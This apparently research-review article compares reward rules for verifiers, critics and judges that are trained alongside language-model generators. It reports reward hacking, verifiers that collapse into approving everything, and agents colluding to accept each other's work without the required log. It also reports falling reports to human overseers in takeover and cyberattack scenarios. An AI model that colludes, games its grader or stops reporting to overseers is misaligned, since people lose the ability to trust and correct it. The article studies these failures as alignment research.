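The rise in scores also overstates the benefit of teamwork, because the average includes runs by a single agent. After training, a team with eight hires beat a single agent by 3.6 points on average. On the benchmarks where the team was ahead, a single agent that produced as much text achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Eight independent attempts followed by a selection step came within a point of the team across 14 benchmarks. The team had a clearer advantage in speed. The researchers estimate that it took about a third as long as the longer single-agent runs. The experiment shows that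 a shared reward can support useful checking, but none of its teams had reviewers who were rewarded for accuracy.

Avalon-M1 anchors its reward in tasks scored by software tests, financial returns and written criteria that another model grades. A reviewer that shares the team's reward has no reason to object to work that fools the grader, because the whole team benefits. Zarov and colleagues had to repair nearly all the publicly available environments they used because of problems that included reward hacking.

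A shared reward also gives agents a reason to report faults to teammates but not to outsiders. In three safety scenarios, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but their reports to human overseers declined during training in two of them, a takeover and a cyberattack. In the third, which involved a doctored safety report, reporting fell midway through training and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the declines occurred because agents received no reward for outside reporting, though their experiments don't isolate its effect.

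### Shared weights

A single model can play both roles and still earn a separate accuracy reward for verifying. In *V1*, Singh and colleagues have the model compare two programs and give each a score v between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, each score earns

1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

and the verifier receives the average for the pair. The cut-off at 0.2 prevents what they call "safe bet collapse", in which the verifier gives every program a score of about 0.5.

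Without the cut-off, hedging would never be the better choice on average, but it would reduce the reward only slightly. If a verifier estimates that a program has a 60% chance of being correct, its expected reward would be 0.6 for a score of 1 and 0.5 for a score of 0.5. An uncertain verifier would therefore have little incentive to give a clear verdict. With the cut-off, the hedge earns nothing, so the difference grows from 0.1 to 0.6.

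Singh and colleagues address empty programs by excluding pairs in which both programs are wrong. In principle, this remedy is incomplete, because a blank attempt and a correct attempt at the same problem still make an easy pair. However, a generator that submits a blank gives up that attempt's chance of passing the tests.

With both safeguards, the shared model improved at writing programs as well as judging them. Singh and colleagues gave each method eight samples per problem. Ordinary training used all eight for writing programs, while *V1* used four for writing and four for verification. *V1* still raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, another programming benchmark. Training the verifier on the model's current programs also worked better than training it on programs collected beforehand. Sharing weights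 can apparently help when test results determine both rewards.

The danger is greater when the model's own verdict is the generator's reward. Let θ stand for the shared weights, π(y) for the probability of answer y, and R(y) for the score the model gives that answer. The average reward then changes in two ways:

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

The first term shifts probability towards answers that already score well. The second raises the scores of answers the model already gives, and is zero when the verifier is separate and frozen. When the generator and verifier share weights, both terms increase the measured reward, but only the first can improve the answers. Dash and colleagues identify this coupling as one cause of the always-yes collapse in *Soft-SVeRL*. They also point out that the model is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it tends to give.

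Their stabilised method maximises

J = J_gen + λ_v J_ver − λ_p J_part

J_gen is the checklist reward that led to collapse when used alone. J_ver rewards verdicts that match labels. Some labels are known in advance, and only these provide a check independent of the model. The rest come from the model voting repeatedly on its current answers. With eight votes on an item, six or more "yes" votes make a positive example and three or fewer make a negative one.

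J_part is the rate of "yes" votes on items that received at least one "yes" vote in responses that failed some part of the checklist. The minus sign penalises this rate. These items can include ones that the response really satisfied, which may be why a heavier penalty worked less well. The table shows accuracy on IFEval after 100 training steps, starting from 73.9%.

| Stabilisation | Accuracy |
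|---|---|
| Known labels, three votes, penalty weight of 0.5 | 74.8% |
| The same, penalty weight of 0.1 | 75.6% |
| The same, plus labels from the model's votes | 76.3% |
| The same, with eight votes | 77.0% |

The full method avoided collapse and gained about 3 points. A separate, frozen GPT-OSS-20B verifier raised accuracy to 82.4% after 200 steps. Sharing weights removes the need to run a second model, but a stronger outside verifier was much more useful in these runs.

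### Majority votes as labels

A developer without labels can ask the generator the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the generator for giving it. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this leads to a "consensus trap", in which training makes the answers more uniform, including on problems where the majority is wrong.

Early in training, majority-vote rewards can be mostly accurate even when the majority answer is wrong, because they still correctly give nothing to other wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 12, and out of 100 attempts, 30 answer 15, 10 answer 12 and 60 give various other wrong answers. The majority rule picks 15, so it wrongly rewards 30 attempts and wrongly denies a reward to 10, but it correctly gives nothing to the other 60, making 60% of the rewards right. If training then moves 95 attempts to 15, at most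 5% are right. With a small Qwen model, Pan and colleagues saw the accuracy of majority-vote rewards fall from about 95% to 80%, while the majority answer stayed correct on about 70% of problems.

The method trains one model as both generator and verifier. Before training on a problem, the model checks up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and discards the problem unless it judges most of them correct. The verifier is rewarded for calling the majority answer correct and the least common answer incorrect, with equal numbers of each. Both roles can also earn a formatting reward.

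This has the form of an accuracy reward, but the label can be wrong. When a wrong majority answer passes the filter, the generator earns a reward for giving it and the verifier for approving it, so the two in effect share a reward for the same mistake. The method relies on the majority being right more often than not, and on wrong solutions containing faults that the verifier can learn to recognise from other problems.

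Within those limits, it worked. The share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. Final accuracy, after the model had a chance to revise its answers, was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with majority voting alone across three models. Freezing the verifying role removed most of the benefit. The trained verifier still accepted about half of the wrong answers it checked, down from about 78% early in training, and rejected about 5% of the correct ones. (Pan and colleagues use "false positive rate" for that 5%, the opposite of its meaning here.)

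A comparison method that combined majority labels with an existing training recipe had the opposite problem. Its verifier learned to reject everything, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. Pan and colleagues blame an imbalance in the examples, because majority solutions resemble one another while wrong answers vary widely. This method also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much the imbalance contributed.

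### Self-play with no anchor

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, removes even the majority vote. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answers school mathematics problems, judges its own answers without a reference, and then trains to prefer an answer it accepted over one it rejected. Zhou checked the final answers against the answer key only to measure progress, not to train the model. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer without first reasoning at length.

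Over two rounds of self-play, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control run, Zhou kept the training method and data but rewarded exact matches with the key. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training algorithm.

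The judge's overstatement has a simple upper limit. Let A be the generator's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and M the share of correct answers it rejects. Then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − A)F − AM ≤ 1 − A

The judge overstates accuracy by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. With an initial accuracy of 0.209, the gap between judged and actual accuracy could reach 0.791, and self-play produced a gap of 0.735. When the model could reason first, accuracy started at 0.836 and the gap was only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers in that run, so the gap was smaller mostly because the generator was better. For the same reason, good results on easy problems are weak evidence of how a self-judging system will behave on hard ones.

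Other models also fell for the new errors. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own family and size | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Three judges from different families, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

The last row comes from the mildest of three runs; the average across all three was 65% after self-play. Using the three-judge panel as the training reward made matters worse. The panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and a separate judge not used in training also became easier to fool. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and these judges made many of the same ones.

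The order in which the judge worked made far more difference. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the generator's if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the generator's answer. A judge that solves a problem independently and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge told to recompute far exceeded that limit, so it was still relying on the generator's answer.

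Zhou also based the training reward on the judge's own solution, produced without seeing the generator's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat. Conditions were favourable for this remedy, since the judge could solve 93% of the problems alone, which made its answers nearly an answer key. The generator, unable to reason at length, solved about 20%. On harder programming problems, solving the problem before judging made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge overstate accuracy slightly more, though it helped larger judges.

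Self-play doesn't always end this way. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

### Which model drifted

Zhou separated drift in the generator from drift in the judge by showing the original, frozen judge wrong answers from before and after self-play. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, which is nearly all of the increase seen in self-play. Since the judge was frozen, this increase must come from changes in the generator. The transfer to other judges supports this reading. Using a frozen verifier, Hong and colleagues showed that drift in the generator alone can also lower accuracy, which fell by 16 points with the Qwen model.

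In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) directly measured drift in the verifier, called the judge, using two small networks instead of language models. The generator writes a sequence of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed quality hidden from the judge. Sarr could therefore calculate exactly how well the judge's ranking of all outputs matched their true ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

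| How the judge trained | Final quality | Match with true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| After every generator update | 1.59 | 0.449 |
| Not at all | 1.61 | 0.718 |
| Once every 10 generator updates | 1.91 | 0.674 |
| The same, with true labels for a 5% sample | 1.98 | 0.715 |

In the first row, the judge's scores kept rising after true quality had stopped improving. Freezing the judge preserved its accuracy but hardly improved the outputs, so drift in the judge can't fully explain the stalled progress. The generator had also narrowed to a few outputs almost immediately, which left little room to find better ones. Slower judge updates kept the generator exploring for longer. It is unknown how well these figures carry over to language models, but *RL Tango* also updated its verifier only once for every three generator steps.

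In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the initial language model as the verifier, and accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost unchanged from the start. When the verifier instead shared weights with the generator and collapsed into always answering yes, accuracy fell about 19 points by step 400. The comparison is rough because the runs differ in length, but it suggests that most of the drop came from the verifier changing during training.

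Developers can test for each kind of drift separately. They can score a fixed set of labelled answers with each successive verifier to see how the verifier changes, and score each successive generator's wrong answers with one frozen verifier to see how the generator changes. Both tests need some true labels, even if training uses none.

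## Comparisons of reward rules within one system

Most of the comparisons so far change something besides the verifier's reward. *RLAC* froze the critic but never trained it under a different rule. Agarwal and colleagues varied the generator's rewards along with the verifier's, and the researchers who added an opponent to selective rationalization also added a third network. A few experiments come closer to isolating the verifier's reward because they keep the models and tasks the same and mainly change that reward.

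### Dividing a score or agreeing on one

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, programming and science problems without using the answers. One copy writes a solution, one lists its faults, and one reads both and gives a score τ of 1, 2 or 3. A 3 means that the solution is right and the criticism fails. The training program picks a copy at random for each step, so every copy learns every role. The rewards are:

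Solver: (τ − 1)/2

Evaluator: (3 − τ)/2

These always add up to 1. The scorer earns 0 for any score in the right format and −1 otherwise, so its reward doesn't depend on who wins.

Xue and colleagues compared this method with two variants. In one, they removed the scorer, and evaluators gave verdicts directly. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the evaluators earned rewards for agreeing with one another. In the other, they removed the evaluator, and the agents scored solutions without reading criticism. The accuracies in the table are averages over seven benchmarks.

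| Training | Average reward | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Solver and evaluator divide the score | Stays near 0.5 | 55.7% | 58.9% |
| Evaluators earn rewards for agreeing | Rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| No evaluator | Falls from 0.8 | 53.4% | 56.2% |

The evaluators rewarded for agreeing came to approve every solution, which gave both roles the maximum reward. Without an evaluator, the agents became increasingly strict. Xue and colleagues don't establish why, and a scorer that earns 0 for any valid score gains nothing by being strict. Dash and colleagues' shared verifier also grew permissive, and they warn that penalizing approval too heavily can cause the opposite problem by suppressing the positive verdicts that the generator learns from.

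The rising reward is a clear example of mutual approval, but it doesn't show that opposed rewards prevent it, because the variant that collapsed lacked both the scorer and the opposed rewards. A direct test would keep all three steps and give the evaluator the same reward as the solver. Xue and colleagues don't report such a test.

The steady average of 0.5 isn't evidence of healthy training either, because two rewards that add up to 1 average 0.5 even if every score is wrong. Xue and colleagues also measured how often the scores matched the true answers during training, which is a better check. If their figures all describe the same solutions, the scoring step initially approved about 20% of correct solutions and 19% of wrong ones, so it was close to guessing. It approved 38% of correct solutions and 32% of wrong ones after 10 training steps, and 29% and 24% after 30 steps. The solver therefore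 learned from a very weak signal. The fall from 38% to 29% in approval of correct solutions also resembles the debate experiments, where critics learned to persuade the judge to reject good answers.

One of their sample exchanges shows how a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. The solver had to find the length of a copper wire and used a radius ten times too large. The evaluator listed four errors, but only the radius error was real, and it gave the solver's wrong answer as the correct one. The scorer then rejected the solution for using an "incorrect value" of π, although the solver's value was correct.

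The differences in accuracy are also small. The variant without a scorer lost less than 0.1 points on single attempts. The variant without an evaluator lost 0.8 points, all from nine HumanEval problems, because its gains and losses on the other six benchmarks cancel out. Xue and colleagues write that these comparisons used two agents, but the scores they print for the full method match their four-agent run. Their two-agent run gained only 0.3 points on single attempts and 0.9 on the most common answer. The direction the rewards moved is therefore better evidence than the final accuracies.

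### Rewarding a critic for the revised answer

A critic can also comment on an answer and earn its reward from the generator's revision, which is checked against an answer key. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several such rewards while keeping the generator's weights frozen. The experiment shows what each reward teaches a critic, but it can't show whether a critic and generator trained together would drift.

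Let A be 1 if the original answer is right and B be 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The three rewards are:

Final answer: B

Improvement: B − A

Correction: 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 otherwise

With the final-answer and improvement rewards, the critic preserved right answers but corrected too few wrong ones. With the correction reward, it prompted more changes, which fixed more wrong answers but put more right ones at risk. Under every rule, the critic became better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind.

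An example shows how the rewards produce these habits. Suppose the critic gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, and asking for a revision corrects 30% of wrong answers but makes 20% of right ones wrong.

| Reward | Leave the answer alone | Ask for a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Improvement | 0 | −0.05 |
| Correction | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The final-answer and improvement rewards favour the same critique because the improvement reward is just the final-answer reward minus A, which the critic can't change. The final-answer reward is also a shared reward, since the critic earns exactly what the revised answer earns. It depends on an answer key, but it doesn't directly reward the critic for correctly classifying the original answer as right or wrong.

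Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages of 500 steps. In stage one, it earned an accuracy reward for its verdict on the original answer. In stage two, it maximised

B + β₁ × (1 if the verdict matches the key) − β₂ × (KL divergence from the stage-one critic)

The last two terms preserve what the critic learned in stage one while B trains it to give useful advice. The table shows results on the MATH benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator. CTRL, an earlier method, trains the critic on the outcome of the revision, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

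| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Stage one only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage two only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both, with only B in stage two | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Another of their runs gives a rough idea of the noise. They replaced B in stage two with B − A, which should teach the critic the same thing, but accuracy after revision fell by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. Removing the accuracy reward and KL penalty from stage two lowered it by 1.3 and 3.2 points, so the evidence that these terms improve the final answers is weak, at least on AQuA. The evidence that they improve verdicts is stronger, because removing them lowered the share of correct verdicts by 5.1 and 8.3 points,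 compared with 0.2 and 1.5 for the B − A replacement.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, ran the reverse test. They took a critic trained only for correct verdicts and continued its training with or without an extra reward for successful revisions. The critic could earn this reward only when it had correctly identified an answer as wrong. The generator's accuracy after revision on AIME 2025 was 21.2% with the extra reward and 19.6% without it. The gains were similar on AIME 2024 (23.0% versus 21.7%) and on a larger set of olympiad problems (55.7% versus 53.6%).

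A critic's accuracy in judging answers also proved a poor guide, on its own, to its usefulness. Before reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues' critic judged 80.6% of answers correctly on AIME 2025, but its advice raised the generator's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. If the test used the generator's ordinary answers, a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right about 86% of the time.

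*ReCrit* (2026) likewise reports that rewarding a critic only for the final answer taught it little. The main improvement came when the reward depended on whether each answer had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. All of these experiments use an answer key, and none gives the critic and generator opposing rewards. They show that a shared reward anchored to an answer key can teach a critic to help the generator without teaching it to judge whether answers are correct, and that adding a reward for accurate judgments largely corrects this.

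### Three critic rewards without an answer key

Essays and research reports have no answer key from which to compute an accuracy reward. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) compared three critic rewards on such tasks. The generator and critic both started from Qwen3-8B, and a frozen judge, gpt-oss-120B, supplied all the rewards.

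With an outcome reward, the judge compared the answer before and after revision and rewarded the critic if the revision was better. With a critique-quality reward, the judge rated the critique without seeing the revision. With the third reward, TAIScore, the judge read the task, answer, critique and revision together. It assessed whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed the critique, whether that weakness improved and whether the result still fitted the task. It then gave an overall score from 1 to 10, which became the critic's reward.

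Each critic then helped train the generator. The generator revised its answers using the critiques, a judge that couldn't see the critiques picked the improved revisions, and the generator trained to prefer these over its original answers. The table gives scores out of 100 on WritingBench, where the generator began at 72.33.

| Source of critiques | Revised answers, before training | Answers after training |
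|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Critic trained on outcomes | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Critic trained on TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| The same, co-trained in three rounds | | 76.72 |

TAIScore did best, though after training it was only 0.33 points ahead of the outcome reward. The published margins of error cover repeated sampling from the same trained models, not repeated training. The gap was larger on a creative-writing test, where TAIScore scored 53.78 and the outcome reward 45.14. People who compared 50 pairs of answers preferred the TAIScore generator to the one trained with the 120-billion-parameter critic by 35 to 7. They did not compare TAIScore with either of the other trained critics.

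An outcome reward can credit a critic for an improvement that the generator would have made anyway. Even without a critique, a second attempt raised the score by about 1 point. Critiques of the generator's own answer raised it by 2.78 points, while critiques taken from unrelated answers raised it by only 0.55, so the generator was responding to the content of the critiques. A good critique can also fail because the generator can't act on it. When Kim and colleagues tried larger untrained critics, the judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revisions hardly improved.

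Co-training added another 0.76 points, and people preferred the co-trained generator's answers by 36 to 5. However, that generator also learned from fresh answers in each of three rounds, while the other generators trained once on the same total number of examples. A run with three rounds and a fixed critic would show how much of the gain came from updating the critic.

Kim and colleagues tested how closely a critic becomes fitted to its partner by training the 8-billion-parameter generator with critics trained for two other generators. The generator scored 74.62 with the critic trained for Llama-3.2-3B, 75.08 with the one trained for Qwen3-4B and 75.96 with its own. Most of the benefit transferred, which suggests that the critics did not rely mainly on a private code with their partners, since such a code would probably be useless to another generator.

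None of the three rewards sets the critic against the generator, so the experiment compares ways of crediting a helpful critic. The results also depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company, picked the same best critique as the judge for 89.5% of 200 prompts. This agreement makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of one judge, but different models can share blind spots, as Zhou found with panels of judges.

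### A shared score for correct verdicts

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduced the game described in the first section, in which agents accepted each other's work without the required log. The agents' joint score included 10 points for each verdict that matched the truth about the work, so it was a shared reward built from two accuracy rewards. Even so, Luo and colleagues report that agents in the study came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. The logs typically ran from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the agents could exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode.

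The other agent's verdict adds the same amount to the score whatever an agent decides, so the agent's choice depends only on what its own verdict earns. As the first section showed, blind acceptance then earns more than blind rejection whenever p, the probability that the peer is right, is above one half. At p = 0.87, only a penalty above about 11 would reverse this. A developer would have to recalculate the penalty as the agents improved, and a very large penalty would let rare mistakes dominate training.

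Opposing the agents' rewards wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a reviewer earned 1 for each real error it flagged and lost 1 for each false alarm. At p = 0.87, rejecting blindly would earn 0.13 − 0.87 = −0.74, so the reviewer would again accept everything. Without the penalty for false alarms, it would reject everything. Rejecting everything would comply with the rule in this game but would be useless once the logs could get through. Neither rule rewards the reviewer for obtaining the evidence it lacks.

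More capable agents have a stronger incentive to accept, but how often they accepted didn't exactly match that incentive. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues set aside for testing, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%), and both agents accepted without the log in 82% of episodes. Gemma 4 31B solved 86% of tasks, but both agents accepted without the log in only 14% of episodes.

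*PROVE*, Luo and colleagues' method, keeps the game's score but trains the weights on the evidence-based reward described in the first section. Under that reward, rejecting is better without the log, whatever the value of p, but checking the log well is better than always rejecting.

The method also credits each action separately. A verdict earns its own reward, a message earns the average of both agents' verdict rewards, and a private reflection earns the reward of the agent's next verdict. Calls that work on the agent's own task earn 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. This own-task reward protects the generator's role, which shares weights with the verifier's. Task success was 80.8% after four updates without this reward, compared with 86.7% with it.

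Training took 192 interactions of six episodes each. In the full ten-episode game, joint acceptance fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69.0% for its partner, so the improvement doesn't depend on both agents following the rule.

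It is clearer that the method taught agents to respect the evidence rule than that it taught them to find errors. Across all the tests, the share of verdicts that accepted faulty work fell from 9.8% to 4.0%. Nearly all of that fall came from episodes where the log couldn't be sent and the trained agents rejected almost everything. In episodes where the log could be sent, the share fell only from about 9.1% to 7.5%, judging from the published figures.

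Luo and colleagues also didn't train the same model on the game's original score or on a penalty for accepting wrong work. They argue against those rewards mathematically, and their experiment compares a model trained on their own reward with the same model without that training. The experiment shows that an evidence-based reward works in this game, but it doesn't measure how much better that reward is than the alternatives.

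### Learning in memory and learning in weights

The agents in Shi and colleagues' game learned to break the rule through their private reflections, without any change to their weights. In the original study's runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. A rejecting agent accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a reflection and 11.4% of the time after other reflections.

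In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what sustains this behaviour once it has started. For each of three models, he saved the histories of 15 pairs after their second joint acceptance, then resumed each history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
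|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Acceptance without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and memory is erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 10-point penalty had no statistically significant effect over four episodes, even though it made rejection better than blind acceptance at any success rate p below 100%. With the penalty, blind acceptance earns 10p − 10, which is never above zero, and rejection earns 10(1 − p), which is never below zero. The same is true of *PROVE*'s training reward, under which rejection is also better at any success rate below 100%. The agents had a record of being rewarded for accepting, and a few lower scores without an explanation didn't outweigh it.

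The habit also persisted when one agent was replaced. With the reward stopped, the remaining agent kept accepting its new partner's work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the new partner never accepted. With the reward still running, new partners learned to accept too. For GPT-6-Luna, joint acceptance became established within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

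The agents could still check each other's work, however. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work, its partner accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. Making it possible to follow the rule worked better than changing the reward.

Training changes the weights, so its effects remain when an agent starts with an empty memory. *PROVE*'s trained agents received the misleading feedback more than three times as often as untrained agents because they rejected more often. After being told that a rejection was wrong, they wrote a reflection relaxing the rule 32% of the time, down from 78%. They then accepted without the log after 9% of those reflections, down from 72%.

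The same persistence would make a bad habit harder to remove. A verifier that judges one answer at a time has no memory to store a tacit arrangement in, but co-training can still build leniency into its weights, as it did in *CoMAS* when evaluators earned rewards for agreeing. Erasing a lenient agent's memory therefore helps locate the cause. If the leniency disappears, the agent learned it during the interaction, and if it remains, the cause is in the weights or the prompt.
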